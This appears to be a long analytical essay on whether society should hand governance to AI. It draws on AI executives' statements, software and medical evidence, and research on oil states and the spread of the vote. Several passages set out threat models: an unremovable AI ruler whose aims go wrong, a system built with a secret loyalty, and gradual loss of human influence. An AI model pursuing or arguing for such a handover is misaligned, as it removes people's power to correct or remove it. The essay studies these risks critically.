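Most of Amodei's earlier remarks fit this distinction, since driving and surgery are tasks. The 2024 essay's remarks about the economy fit less well, because deciding who gets what is a large part of governing. The Straits Times notes that his reply did not address his past remarks. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds the denial consistent with everything Amodei has said in public. Williams does not believe the denial, partly because other leaders at Anthropic have been more explicit. The reporting is decent evidence that some employees favour a handover, but weak evidence that Amodei does.

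An AI system can also easily go from carrying out a task to governing. Suppose a hospital system ranks patients who need a kidney. If a legislature has decided that those who have waited longest come first, the system is carrying out a task. If the same system works out for itself which patients most deserve to live, it is governing. The difference is whether people chose the aim and can still change it. If officials delegate enough separate tasks, they could slide into the gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe, without ever deciding to hand over power.

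Other executives also declared their support for human control. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, had written on 22 November that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" and said that curing cancer would be a "terrible sales pitch" if people had to give up all control over the future in return. But nobody in the dispute has shown that a cure would require this, and under Amodei's distinction, designing the drug is only a task.

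Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without building anything different. This is partly true, since all of these companies sell products that automate more and more work. But OpenAI made a more specific commitment on 30 November, when Altman and Greg Brockman wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that there should be limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Altman had already warned in August that a handful of companies or people might end up controlling AI, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026). OpenAI is one of those companies, so someone outside it would have to enforce the limits.

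Mowshowitz argues that none of the companies has a workable alternative to handing control to AI, and that every other plan is at least as bad, except not building superintelligence. The computer scientist Boaz Barak has suggested using trustworthy AI to monitor other AI systems and keep people in control. Mowshowitz replies that even this would require a cap on the rate of progress, which Barak does not know how to set.

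### The arguments for and against a handover

The best argument for a handover is that refusing one could kill people. If road accidents kill 40,000 people a year in some country and AI drivers would halve that number, insisting on human drivers means 20,000 avoidable deaths a year. The supporters Mills describes apply the same reasoning to curing diseases and preventing disasters. They say that if AI demonstrably does these things better than any person, clinging to control is irrational or even unethical. A health minister who overruled an AI that was a better judge of epidemics would have to justify the resulting deaths to the families.

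Democracies already accept a version of this argument. Many let central banks set interest rates because elected politicians are tempted to cut them before an election. The blogger Scott Alexander, whom Teslo quotes, would go much further. He says that if people built a godlike AI and were satisfied that it fully shared their aims, they might as well ask it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". This is the most complete of the five versions of handover that Parekh (2026), in *AI*, places on a scale from "Kemalist AI" through "President Claude", "Parliament of Angels" and "Night Watchman" to "God".

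Driving differs from governing because almost everyone agrees that fewer crashes are better, and the passenger still chooses the destination. Much of politics is disagreement about goals. AI might predict exactly how many jobs a carbon tax would eliminate and how many floods it would prevent, but that would not settle how to weigh a job today against a flood in eighty years. Voters who lose that argument can accept the result because they had a fair say and can try again at the next election. They could not try again under a permanent AI ruler, whereas parliaments can change a central bank's instructions or abolish the bank.

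Teslo also argues that in the optimistic vision of handover, people would be well looked after but would no longer decide where their civilisation was going. She asks what democracy would mean in such a world, and when most of humanity would have agreed to it. Elon Musk's prediction that superintelligence will leave people "like pet Labradors" illustrates her worry, since a Labrador may have excellent food and medical care but has no say in where the family lives.

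Being unable to take power back from an AI ruler is a problem even for someone who cares only about welfare. Suppose people get 100 units of welfare a year under human government and 120 under an AI ruler, but each year there is a 1 percent chance that the ruler's aims go wrong, after which people get nothing. If nobody can remove the ruler, expected welfare in year *n* is 120 × 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 100 in the nineteenth year and keeps falling. If people could remove the ruler within a year of a failure, they would lose at most one year's welfare and then return to 100.

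This example leaves out the risk that human governments could also destroy everything, for instance in a nuclear war. If that risk were also 1 percent a year, the AI ruler would be the better choice in every year. Supporters of a permanent handover therefore need evidence that AI would be about as safe as human government, or safer, over a very long time, and they need it before anyone has watched such a system govern for even a decade. EconoTimes' *Ruxandra Teslo Warns Superintelligent AI Could Leave People Without Political Agency* (2026) reports Teslo's argument that people who gave up oversight could not know whether the system stayed on their side. Later generations would also have to live with a choice they never made.

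Supporters could reply that a means of removing the AI ruler is itself dangerous, because whoever controls it could stage a coup. This is a serious objection, and the sensible answer is to divide that control so that no president or company can change the system's aims without, say, a court and a legislature agreeing. A permanent handover would not avoid the danger, because someone has to build the system, decide that it is trustworthy and give it its first instructions, and it could have a secret loyalty by then. The 23 percent estimate also applies to futures in which AI reliably does what its controllers want. People would be most tempted to hand over power in those futures, and might find that they had handed it to the AI's controllers.

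### Who gets to decide

In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, Lovely (2026) objects that Amodei says legitimate democratic processes should govern AI, but nobody voted on whether to build a technology that he himself calls a "general labor substitute for humans". Lovely argues that a legitimate process would begin with that question, and compares Amodei to an entrepreneur who builds the first nuclear weapons and is merely open to governments having a say in their use.

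Amodei's position gives this criticism some force. Anthropic once asked about 1,000 Americans to help revise the principles that guide Claude, but the company decided what to do with their answers. In February Amodei suggested that representative governments might have input into those principles, but said he would not do this today because legislation is so slow. In September he told CBS that elected governments might jointly oversee the technology, and that this would take years. He has also written that what he calls powerful AI could arrive as soon as 2027, which, as Lovely points out, may be before democratic oversight is in place.

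Amodei has since become more specific. In a new essay, he lists five things he says AI legislation needs to include (mentioned in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI #197*). Lovely's objection would still stand if legislators could only set the rules for building AI and not decide whether companies should build it.

Democracies have rarely voted on an invention before someone made it. There was no referendum on the internet, for example. But Amodei cannot easily use this defence, because he says AI is far more consequential than ordinary inventions. Lovely's claim that the public would vote no is less well supported. Castro reports one survey in which 57 percent of Americans opposed a data centre in their community and another that found broad support for more oversight. Both suggest distrust of the industry, but someone can oppose a nearby data centre and still want the medicines that AI might discover.

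A vote in one country could also backfire. If a democracy stopped alone, an autocracy could overtake it more easily, which nonplus estimates is one of the two most likely routes to extreme concentration of power. Voters would need to know whether rival countries would stop too. That is a reason to negotiate with those countries before a vote, but it does not give a few executives the right to decide for everyone else.

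## Does more intelligence help only inside accountable institutions?

Supporters of a permanent handover expect a wise enough AI to benefit people even if nobody can correct or remove it. If more intelligence helps only inside accountable institutions, they are wrong. *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence*, a January 2025 essay in Arena Magazine, argues similarly that surplus intelligence will not keep a country powerful for long if its institutions work badly. Its example is a drug that AI designs for a single patient. American regulators approve drugs through clinical trials, and nobody can run an ordinary trial of a drug made for one person. AI could suggest a better approval process, but people have been suggesting improvements to American health care for decades, and the country lacks the political will to adopt them.

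That example is about how much benefit AI brings, but institutions may also decide who gets it. Suppose AI discovers a cheap cure for malaria. Factories, regulators and clinics would determine how many doses reach patients. Whether poor patients could afford them would depend on patents, prices and public budgets. A dictatorship could be very good at producing the doses and still reserve them for its supporters. So well-run organisations might be enough for a large benefit, and accountability might matter mainly for how widely people share it.

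### How much of AI's work becomes useful

The most detailed measurements come from software development. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They combined public records of the developers' work with Microsoft's data on their use of AI tools. They compared each developer who adopted a tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. The tools ranged from software that completes lines of code as the programmer types to agents that carry out whole tasks alone. The table shows the combined effect of adopting all of them.

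| Measure of output | With AI tools, relative to without |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Saved sets of changes, or "commits" | 2.8 times |
| Changes submitted for review | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180 percent, but releases, the finished versions that users can install, rose by only 30 percent. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to work that people still do, such as reviewing code. They estimate that AI's output is a poor substitute for this work, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. An elasticity of zero means that neither can replace the other.

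A simplified example shows how restrictive that is. Let *A* be the amount of code and *H* the human effort spent reviewing it, with both starting at 1 and counting equally. At an elasticity of 0.25, output is

(½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3).

Doubling *A* while *H* stays the same raises output by 21 percent, and no increase in *A* alone can raise it by more than 26 percent. Any further gain requires more reviewers, or AI that can do some of the reviewing.

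The extra releases may not have helped users much. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in major online stores, but people's total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four marketplaces studied. The new apps may be poor, or users may need longer to find them. The study also leaves out programs that companies write for their own use, which may provide some of the benefit. The developers chose when to adopt AI, and perhaps did so when they were about to start a large project, although the researchers checked for this by applying the same method to tools that don't use AI.

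A similar gap has opened between finding security flaws and fixing them. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which uses its models to search important software for flaws. Much of that software is open source, so anyone can read and reuse the code. By 2 November, according to Anthropic's public count (Anthropic, 2026), the models had found 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 94 percent as real. Anthropic and its partners had reported 5,087 flaws, many without an independent check, to the people who maintain the software, who had fixed 629.

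VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes, 15 of them since early September, and calls the result a failure. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that VulnCheck counts the flaws that Anthropic's public ledger marks as fixed, while the figure of 629 covers every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to the report. The higher figure therefore measures repairs better, but even by that count maintainers have fixed only about one in eight of the flaws reported to them. Neither company is neutral, since VulnCheck sells data about security flaws and Anthropic sells the models that find them.

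Anthropic says human review limits how fast it can report software flaws. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) offered free scans to projects that sign up. Some projects receive unchecked reports at their own request, which leaves their maintainers to do the checking.

Some of the reported flaws did not need fixing. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared severity ratings for flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had assessed. Claude rated 91.5 percent of them as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3 percent that way. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe a vulnerability. Checking such reports takes maintainers time, but it spares them from writing fixes for problems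 that are harmless or do not exist.

Large companies seem to have coped better. Anthropic's *Glasswing initial update* reports that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was fixing flaws several times faster than before. These companies pay engineers to fix their products, whereas many open-source maintainers are volunteers. The comparison suggests that the same model helps more where an organisation has staff to act on its findings. However, the evidence comes from Anthropic and its partners, and the number of patches is a poor measure of how many attacks they prevented.

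AI has brought clearer gains in Swedish breast screening, where it was added to a programme that already worked. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of about 106,000 women. For half of them, two radiologists read every scan, as usual. For the other half, AI sorted the scans by risk and highlighted suspicious areas, so that one radiologist read the low-risk scans and two read the high-risk ones. Of all the cancers found at screening or in the following two years, screening caught 80.5 percent with AI and 73.8 percent without it. Both systems correctly cleared 98.5 percent of the women without cancer.

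ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) adds that AI cut the radiologists' reading work by 44 percent. It also says that AI reduced the number of cancers diagnosed between screenings by 12 percent. The rates were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, but chance could explain that difference. The trial's margin of error allows for anything from 35 percent fewer such cancers to 18 percent more. The researchers did not measure whether fewer women died.

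The screening programme used AI for a narrow task and supplied everything else, including the invitations, the scanners and the treatment. It also tracked which women later developed cancer, so the researchers would have noticed if AI had been missing tumours. But the trial did not test AI outside a screening programme, so it cannot show that AI needs one.

Adding a person does not always help either. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an older trial in which doctors diagnosed written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76 percent and those without it 74 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. In another trial in the review, wrong advice from AI misled doctors even though they had been trained on its limits. To benefit from AI, a hospital therefore has to find out when its doctors should trust the system, which it cannot do simply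 by requiring a doctor's signature.

The economist Kevin Bryan expects similar difficulties across the economy. In *Agentic AI as a Social Phenomenon*, a comment on Hadfield and Koh's paper about AI agents, Bryan (2025) supposes that engineers have already built agents that understand their instructions and try to follow them. If a carmaker asked such an agent to buy parts, a worker who feared a faster pace could still hide how much time a new part would save, and a manager might have to sign a 20,000-page contract that no human can understand. Bryan compares such agents to the petrol engine, which transformed farming only after people had developed ploughs to suit it, built grain silos and trained mechanics. Like Narayanan's comparison with the electrification of factories, this makes a delay plausible but does not show how long it would last.

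This evidence supports the view that organisations strongly affect how much benefit AI brings, but it is much less informative about accountability. A secret police force whose cameras identify more suspects than its officers can follow up has a bottleneck too, and removing it would make most people worse off. The software reviewers and the screening programme can both detect AI's mistakes and reject its work. A dictatorship could copy that arrangement in a hospital, where its rulers also want accurate diagnoses, without letting anyone reject the rulers' own decisions.

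### Whether accountable governments spread the gains

Economists have long struggled to measure how much accountable government adds to prosperity, because countries that grow rich can also afford better courts. In a 2001 paper, Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson tried to solve this problem with death rates from the colonial era. They argued that Europeans settled where they expected to survive, and that colonies with many settlers developed institutions that protected property better. If the old death rates affect incomes today only through those institutions, economists can use them to isolate the institutions' effect. The three estimated that this effect explains much of the difference in income between former colonies. They shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics for their work on institutions.

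The data are much weaker than the idea. In a comment on the 2001 paper, also titled *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development*, Albouy (2012) found that only 28 of the 64 countries had death rates from within their own borders. For the other 36, the paper used rates from elsewhere. It took three rates from French military campaigns in western Mali, and used one for Mali, one for Niger and one for five countries as far away as Angola and Uganda. Mali's rate was 2,940 deaths a year per 1,000 soldiers, because the paper had multiplied the toll of a two-month yellow fever epidemic by six.

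Albouy also objects that the paper mixed death rates for soldiers in barracks with rates for soldiers on campaign, who died of disease far more often. It used campaign rates more often for countries that are now poor, which favours its conclusion. Once Albouy dropped the borrowed rates and adjusted for the source of the rest, the link between death rates and property rights almost disappeared. Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2012), in *Hither Thou Shalt Come, But No Further*, reply that dropping those rates discards almost 60 percent of their countries without good reason, since plenty of information exists about how Europeans died there.

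Settlers brought schooling and trading connections as well as property law, so institutions may not explain all of their descendants' wealth. Even with perfect data, the study would also show little about who benefits. The institutions that protected settlers' farms often helped them take land from the people already living there, as when the Sioux lost the Black Hills. Secure property can make a country rich even if its government is accountable to only some of its people.

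Research on democracy is more relevant and uses better data. Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues (2019), in *Democracy Does Cause Growth*, examined 175 countries between 1960 and 2010. In that period they count 122 changes to democracy and 71 changes away from it. A simple before-and-after comparison would be misleading, because countries often become democratic during a slump and might have recovered anyway. They therefore used three methods:

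1. They compared each country's income with the path they would have expected from its own earlier growth and slumps.
2. They compared countries that became democratic with countries that had a similar recent economic history but did not.
3. They used regional waves of democratisation. When similar countries nearby become democratic, a country is more likely to follow for reasons unrelated to its own economy.

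All three suggest that becoming democratic raises income per person by 20 to 25 percent after 25 years. A 20 percent gain is about 0.7 percentage points of extra growth a year. Marginal Revolution's *Is Democracy Doomed?* (2019) points out that this explains little of the income gap between democracies and other countries. Income per person averaged $8,149 in democracies and $2,074 elsewhere, and a 20 percent gain would raise the lower figure only to about $2,490. Still, few other political reforms appear to have an effect that large.

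Average income does not show who gained, since a country's average also rises when only its rich get richer. Better evidence is that democracies had more children in school and lower infant mortality, which suggests that some of the benefit reached ordinary families, though Acemoglu and colleagues describe these findings as less clear-cut than the effect on income. They count a country as democratic if it has competitive elections and some checks on its leaders, even if corruption is widespread. The results therefore show what fairly ordinary democracies achieved in decades when governments still needed their citizens' work.

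### Benefits without accountability

China offers the strongest evidence that AI can thrive under a government its citizens cannot remove. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman, 2023) combined records of Chinese government contracts for facial recognition with data on local protests. After unrest, local governments bought more of the technology, and unrest then fell. To rule out other reasons for the fall, the researchers looked at weather that usually brings people onto the streets. Such weather led to less unrest in places that had bought more facial recognition.

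The companies that won police contracts also gained. They developed more software for both the government and commercial customers, and became more likely to export their products. AI helped the government stay in power, and the government's spending helped the companies improve their AI. The study covers one technology in one country, and cannot show whether Chinese companies would have innovated more under a freer government. But it is enough to refute the idea that AI stagnates without accountability. Commercial customers presumably gained from the better products, while people with grievances against the government found it harder to protest.

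Mathematics provides a more encouraging counterexample. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the way grocers stack oranges. The proof relied on so much computer calculation that twelve referees, after years of work, could say only that they were 99 percent certain it was right. Hales then led a project to rewrite the proof so that a computer could check every step, and the team finished in 2014. A proof-checking program applies the same rules whether a person or an AI wrote the proof. If an AI's proof passes the check, mathematicians can rely on the result without trusting the AI or the company that built it.

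People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they think it means and that the checking program is sound. But these are much smaller tasks than checking a long proof by hand, and anyone with the skills can repeat them. The example suggests that people depend on institutions most when they cannot check a result for themselves. Patients cannot test whether a drug will damage their liver in ten years, so they need regulators who have a reason to be honest.

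A correct result can also benefit the wrong people. Much of the encryption that protects online payments relies on very large numbers being hard to break into their prime factors. A fast way to factor them would work as well for a thief as for a mathematician. If a company discovered one and kept it secret, a computer could check that the method was correct, but that check would not stop the company from reading other people's messages.

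### Shared and lasting benefits

The claim that more intelligence helps only inside accountable institutions is false if "helps" includes any benefit at all. Chinese AI companies improved their products without accountable government. A theorem is equally true under a dictatorship, and someone living under one can benefit from asking a chatbot to explain a medical leaflet.

The claim is stronger for benefits that most people share, but China is still a difficult case. Since the late 1970s, economic growth has lifted hundreds of millions of Chinese people out of poverty without competitive elections. An unaccountable government can spread prosperity when it wants to, or when it needs productive workers. The research on democracy shows only that accountable governments have tended to do somewhat better on average.

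Accountability makes the most difference when a government is wrong. The party that presided over China's recent growth also carried out the Great Leap Forward, a plan for rapid industrialisation that led to a famine between 1959 and 1961. Tens of millions of people died, and citizens could not vote out the leaders responsible. Democracies also make terrible mistakes, but voters can replace leaders who keep repeating them. A study of average growth can easily understate the value of being able to stop a disastrous policy, because disasters on the scale of the Great Leap Forward are rare.

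More capable AI could make it more harmful for people to lack the power to correct and remove whoever controls it. A government with better AI can carry out its plans, including the bad ones, faster and more completely, and the Chinese evidence suggests that it can also make protest less likely. The defensible version of the claim is that people are more likely to share in the benefits of AI, and to keep them, if they have this power. This is weaker than the original claim, but it is still a reason against a permanent handover, because people would give up the power before they knew whether they would need it.

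## Do governments stay accountable when they no longer need their citizens' work?

Drago and Laine think rulers give citizens the power to correct and remove governments mainly because they need people's labour, taxes and military service. No country has yet stopped needing workers because of AI, so the evidence has to come from other cases. The closest is oil, which can make a government rich while employing very few people. The history of the vote is also evidence, because it shows what persuaded rulers to share power.

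### What oil money does to a ruler

Before Kuwait had oil, its ruling family depended on merchants for revenue and had to listen to them. The political scientist Jill Crystal found that oil made the governments of Kuwait and Qatar less accountable to merchants. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross 2001) cites her work among many studies of rentier states. Under the economist Hazem Beblawi's standard definition, a rentier state receives money directly from foreigners who pay for its resource, and only a few people take part in earning it.

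A ruler with oil money can keep taxes low, so citizens have less reason to ask how the government spends them. The ruler can also buy support with jobs and subsidies, keep business groups dependent on the state, or pay for more police. Ross also proposes a slower effect, in which oil makes a country rich without the schooling and skilled jobs that helped people elsewhere to organise and bargain.

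Ross tested the theory with data from 113 countries for 1971 to 1997, scoring each government from 0 to 10 for democracy. Ross compared each score with the country's oil exports as a share of its economy five years earlier, adjusting for income, religion, OECD membership and the country's earlier score. In the model, reliance on oil at the level of Angola or Nigeria lowered a country's score by about 1.5 points. Exports of food and other crops had no such effect, which fits the theory, because farming employs many people and pays little directly to the state.

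The reasons for this effect are less clear from the results. Countries that relied more on taxing incomes, profits and goods became more democratic, but only in the short term. Adding taxes to the model reduced oil's estimated effect by just 17 percent, so low taxes seem to explain a modest part of it. Oil exporters also spent more on their armed forces, though they did not employ more soldiers.

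A bigger problem is that oil states may differ from other countries in ways the model leaves out, such as their colonial history. Ross reports in a footnote that the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant when he adjusted for every fixed difference between countries.

### The dispute over the evidence

Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, followed countries over a much longer period, from 1800 to 2006. They checked whether each of 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals became less democratic as its resource income grew. Eight did, 19 became more democratic and 26 showed no clear pattern. They also used a statistical model of 163 countries and found no harm to democracy from oil, and possibly a small benefit.

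Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and objected to comparing an oil country with its own past. Oil countries became more democratic after the 1970s, but countries without oil democratised further and faster.

Andersen and Ross's other objection is that governments did not receive most of the oil money until the 1970s. A handful of Western companies kept much of the profit until producing countries nationalised the industry or forced the companies to accept new contracts. One study they cite estimates that governments' share of the profits rose from 50 percent in the early 1960s to 98 percent by 1974. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without oil became democracies more than twice as often as those with it.

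The estimated effect is fairly small. When a country's oil income rises by $2,618 per person (one standard deviation), its democracy score falls over five years by 1 point out of 100 if the model places the turning point in 1980, or by 4.7 points if the turning point is 1984. Andersen and Ross calculate that oil explains about 3 percent of the variation in scores within oil-producing countries after 1984. They think the true effect is larger, because their model averages autocracies, which oil helps to survive, with democracies, where oil has no effect on average.

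A later review, *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross 2015), reports a pooled analysis of 29 studies that also found a negative effect of oil on democracy. No country that has successfully moved to democracy since 1960 earned more per person from oil and gas than Mexico. Ross is a party to this dispute, and other specialists remain unconvinced. In *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, Smith and Waldner (2021) point out that results differ by region and that substantial evidence contradicts the theory. They trace the apparent worldwide pattern to particular historical events in the Middle East and North Africa.

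Oil probably helps autocrats stay in power when their governments control the income, but this doesn't establish that governments listen only to people they need. That theory also depends on how citizens behave. Ross's review describes a rare field experiment with 1,863 villagers in Indonesia, in which the researcher prompted some to think about taxation and others to think about a windfall. Only those prompted about taxation monitored officials more closely. People who live on a state payment funded by AI might therefore watch their government less carefully, at least until it threatens the payment.

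### Norway and Kuwait

When prospectors found a major oil field off Norway in 1969, Norwegian governments had answered to an elected parliament for 85 years, and men and women had voted on equal terms since 1913. Parliament later put the oil income into a public investment fund, and a rule now normally limits government spending from the fund to about 3 percent of its value a year. A minister who tried to use the money to stay in office would have faced checks from parliament, the courts, the press and voters.

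Kuwait began exporting oil in 1946 and held its first parliamentary election under its present constitution in 1963. The emir still appoints the prime minister and has suspended parliament several times, most recently in May 2024 for up to four years. Kuwaitis pay no personal income tax. Most employed Kuwaitis work for the state, and foreigners who cannot vote do most of the work in private companies. The country still needs labour, but it can get much of it from people its government does not answer to.

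The contrast suggests that institutions can control the wealth if they exist before it arrives. But Norway never stopped needing its citizens, since most adults there work and pay substantial taxes. It was also already fairly rich. In Ross's 2001 model, a new oil field worth $10 billion a year lowers the democracy score of a country of 20 million people by 0.93 points if its income per person is $800, but by only 0.16 points if it is $8,000. Strong institutions and high incomes usually come together, so we cannot tell from Norway which of them mattered more.

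Research on other democracies is mixed. In Ross's review, some studies find that oil makes them more stable, some find no effect, and others find that it strengthens rich democracies and weakens poor ones. In *Ballots over Barrels*, Swenson and Schmoll study Guyana, which recently became an oil producer and looked likely to suffer for it. They conclude that the threats to democracy and peace there did not come from oil.

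The more consistent finding is that windfalls help incumbents stay in office longer. Seven studies of local or state politics found this, in places including Brazil, India and the United States. In Brazil, extra federal money also came with less educated candidates for mayor, and in mineral-rich parts of India, high mineral prices helped candidates with criminal records win. Elections continued in all these places, but voters became less likely to remove incumbents.

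### How people won the vote

If rulers share power only with people they need, the right to vote should have spread as workers and soldiers became more important. In work published from 2000 onwards, Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue more precisely that Western elites extended the vote because they feared revolution and could not otherwise convincingly promise to share their wealth.

Suppose workers get 10 a year under the elite's rule, or 20 in a year when the elite fears a revolt and shares its wealth. After a revolution they would get 14 every year. They can organise a revolt in only one year out of four. When they can, the elite offers them 20 and promises the same in future, but it will keep the promise only in years when a revolt is possible. Workers can therefore expect an average of 12.5 in later years. If they value next year's income at more than 80 percent of this year's,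 they do better by revolting. Giving them the vote solves the problem, because they can then tax the elite every year, even when they can't revolt.

If workers could revolt in three years out of four, they would expect 17.5 a year without the vote, and the elite could keep buying them off. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest this is why imperial Germany, which had a powerful socialist movement, built a welfare state before it became a democracy. The account fits Britain well. Earl Grey defended the 1832 Reform Act as a way to prevent revolution, and the economists Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found that places near the rural riots of 1830 and 1831 were more likely to elect reformers.

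Mass armies gave people another source of leverage. After Sweden expanded conscription in 1901, reformers demanded "one man, one vote, one gun", and parliament granted the vote to most men by the end of the decade. Britain extended it to nearly all adult men in 1918, and the United States lowered the voting age to 18 during the Vietnam War. But Prussia conscripted men for decades under an electoral system that gave rich men's votes far more weight. Black Americans fought in both world wars and came home to Southern states that prevented most of them from voting.

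Women's suffrage fits less well. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893, although they did not serve in its army or threaten a revolution. People often say Britain gave women the vote as a reward for their work in the First World War, but the 1918 law gave it only to women over 30, and many munitions workers were younger. Swiss men rejected votes for women by two to one in 1959 and approved them by almost the same margin in 1971. Women's economic importance had not changed nearly that much in twelve years, so persuasion must have mattered.

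Retired people do not work or fight, yet pensions are the largest item of social spending in most rich countries. Pensioners vote in large numbers, and younger people expect to need pensions themselves. Once a group has the vote, it can defend its interests without being useful to the government.

These cases show that rights do not always follow economic or military importance. They are less reassuring about AI, because the people who extended rights to others were themselves workers, taxpayers and soldiers whom the state needed. Nobody knows whether such rights would last if the state needed almost no citizens in these roles. In Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, the vote outlasts the threat of revolution, but the rich may still stage a coup if they would lose more from democracy than from the coup.

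### Where AI differs from oil

AI could be worse than oil for accountability in one way, because it could eventually do the work of officials and soldiers as well. An oil state still needs them, along with engineers and foreign buyers, and any of these groups can put pressure on the ruler. Kuwait's private companies rely on workers who can't vote, and AI would give every government access to such a workforce.

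In another way, AI could be safer than oil, because much of the wealth is likely to arise in established democracies, where the evidence for an oil curse is weakest. For now, AI profits go mainly to private companies, whereas oil seems to have protected autocrats only after their governments captured the income. According to a study of five former Soviet republics cited in Ross's 2015 review, oil weakened state institutions only where the government dominated the industry. Public ownership of AI could therefore carry a similar risk, even if politicians introduced it to share the profits.

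The comparison has limits here too. The oil companies of the 1960s were mostly foreign, and governments eventually took over their operations. A large AI company, by contrast, may be based in the country whose government it wants to influence, and that government may depend on the company's systems.

Ireland may be a closer parallel than any oil state. Corporation tax supplies more than a quarter of its tax revenue, and ten companies, several of them American technology firms, pay over half of that corporation tax. The country has remained a stable democracy and has begun saving some of the windfall. This shows that a democracy can handle concentrated revenue, but because Ireland also has high employment, it doesn't show that a democracy can do without workers.

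### Whether voters would share the wealth

frmsaul (2026), in *Inequality <> Democracy <> ASI*, predicts nearly the opposite of the intelligence curse. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) Voters in democracies dislike inequality, the argument goes, but put up with it because they believe that low taxes on capital and inheritance produce growth. Elites have to keep selling them this bargain, partly by helping workers to own homes and shares. Once AI does all the work and decides where to invest, inequality no longer buys any growth. Voters notice and vote against it, so a country can have only two of the three things in the title.

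The argument is persuasive about what voters would want. Someone who opposes a wealth tax today because entrepreneurs might stop working would lose that reason if AI ran the companies. But frmsaul's title is also consistent with a country keeping inequality and superintelligence and giving up democracy. The more voters could take from the owners of AI, the more those owners would gain by weakening elections.

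Alaska shows how voters might behave. It has no state income tax, and since 1982 it has paid almost every resident a yearly dividend from a fund built with oil money. In 1999, voters clearly noticed a threat to their share, and 83 percent rejected a plan to spend some of the fund's earnings on government. But in 2016, after oil prices fell, the governor cut the dividend by about half, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut.

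Goldstein and Salib are encouraged that Marx was wrong to expect falling wages and concentrated capital to end in crisis. Wages rose and political power spread, which they credit to liberal institutions. The political scientist Carles Boix gives more of the credit to technology. In the GovAI talk *Carles Boix and Sir Tim Besley on Democratic Capitalism at the Crossroads*, he argues that nineteenth-century textile mills used mostly unskilled labour, and that the electricity and assembly lines of the early twentieth century made semi-skilled workers valuable. Pay rose and incomes became more equal. Cheap computing later automated many routine jobs, and inequality grew again.

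If Boix is right, democracies shared out the gains of the last century partly because factories needed voters' labor. Boix also gives a reason to doubt that voters would react quickly. Abstention in Western Europe rose from about 15 percent in the early 1970s to about a third, and in the countries he examined it was highest among young people and those on low incomes. Mainstream parties did little to win these people back as long as those parties kept their share of the votes cast. Those who would gain most from redistribution may therefore be the least likely to vote for it, though losing their jobs to AI might change that.

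The professionals who influence politics may not all take the workers' side. *The End Of Upward Mobility* (Milanović and Gilman, 2026) estimates that about 3 percent of Americans are in the top tenth for both income from work and income from capital. A well-paid lawyer with a large share portfolio could lose her salary to AI and still gain from it.

Voters would also need to keep taxing wealth after the first redistribution. Trammell argues in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that once AI can fully replace human labour, nearly everything will eventually belong to those who were richest at the transition, or to their heirs, and especially to those who save most, unless governments tax capital. Wealth would become unequal even if everyone started with the same amount. Suppose two people who do not work receive identical shares that return 10 percent a year. One reinvests the whole return and the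 other spends half of it. After 60 years, the first owns about 94 percent of their combined wealth.

The speed of change is a further difficulty. Dorrell, in *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?*, doubts that democratic institutions could withstand growth of 30 percent a year combined with double-digit unemployment. At that growth rate, an economy nearly triples in a four-year term, so a parliament would soon be governing a much larger economy than the one it was elected to tax. The money to compensate people would exist, but if the legislature took three years to design a tax, the new wealth would stay in private hands for most of its term.

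Voters in established democracies would probably demand a share of the wealth AI creates, and for a while they would have the legal power to take it. They would be much less certain to keep that power if they waited until the wealth had become concentrated.

### What wages and taxes can reveal

Labour's share of income gives some idea of how much an economy depends on human work. In the United States, workers' pay came to about 54 percent of the output of non-farm businesses in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest share since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. This is lower than the 60 percent of national income mentioned earlier partly because business output also has to cover the replacement of worn-out equipment. The International Labour Organization put the worldwide share at about 52 percent in 2024, down from about 54 percent two decades before.

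AI did not cause most of this decline. Much of the fall in the United States happened between 2000 and the early 2010s, and trade and the growth of very profitable firms are among the more likely causes. A record low is therefore not yet evidence that governments can manage without workers.

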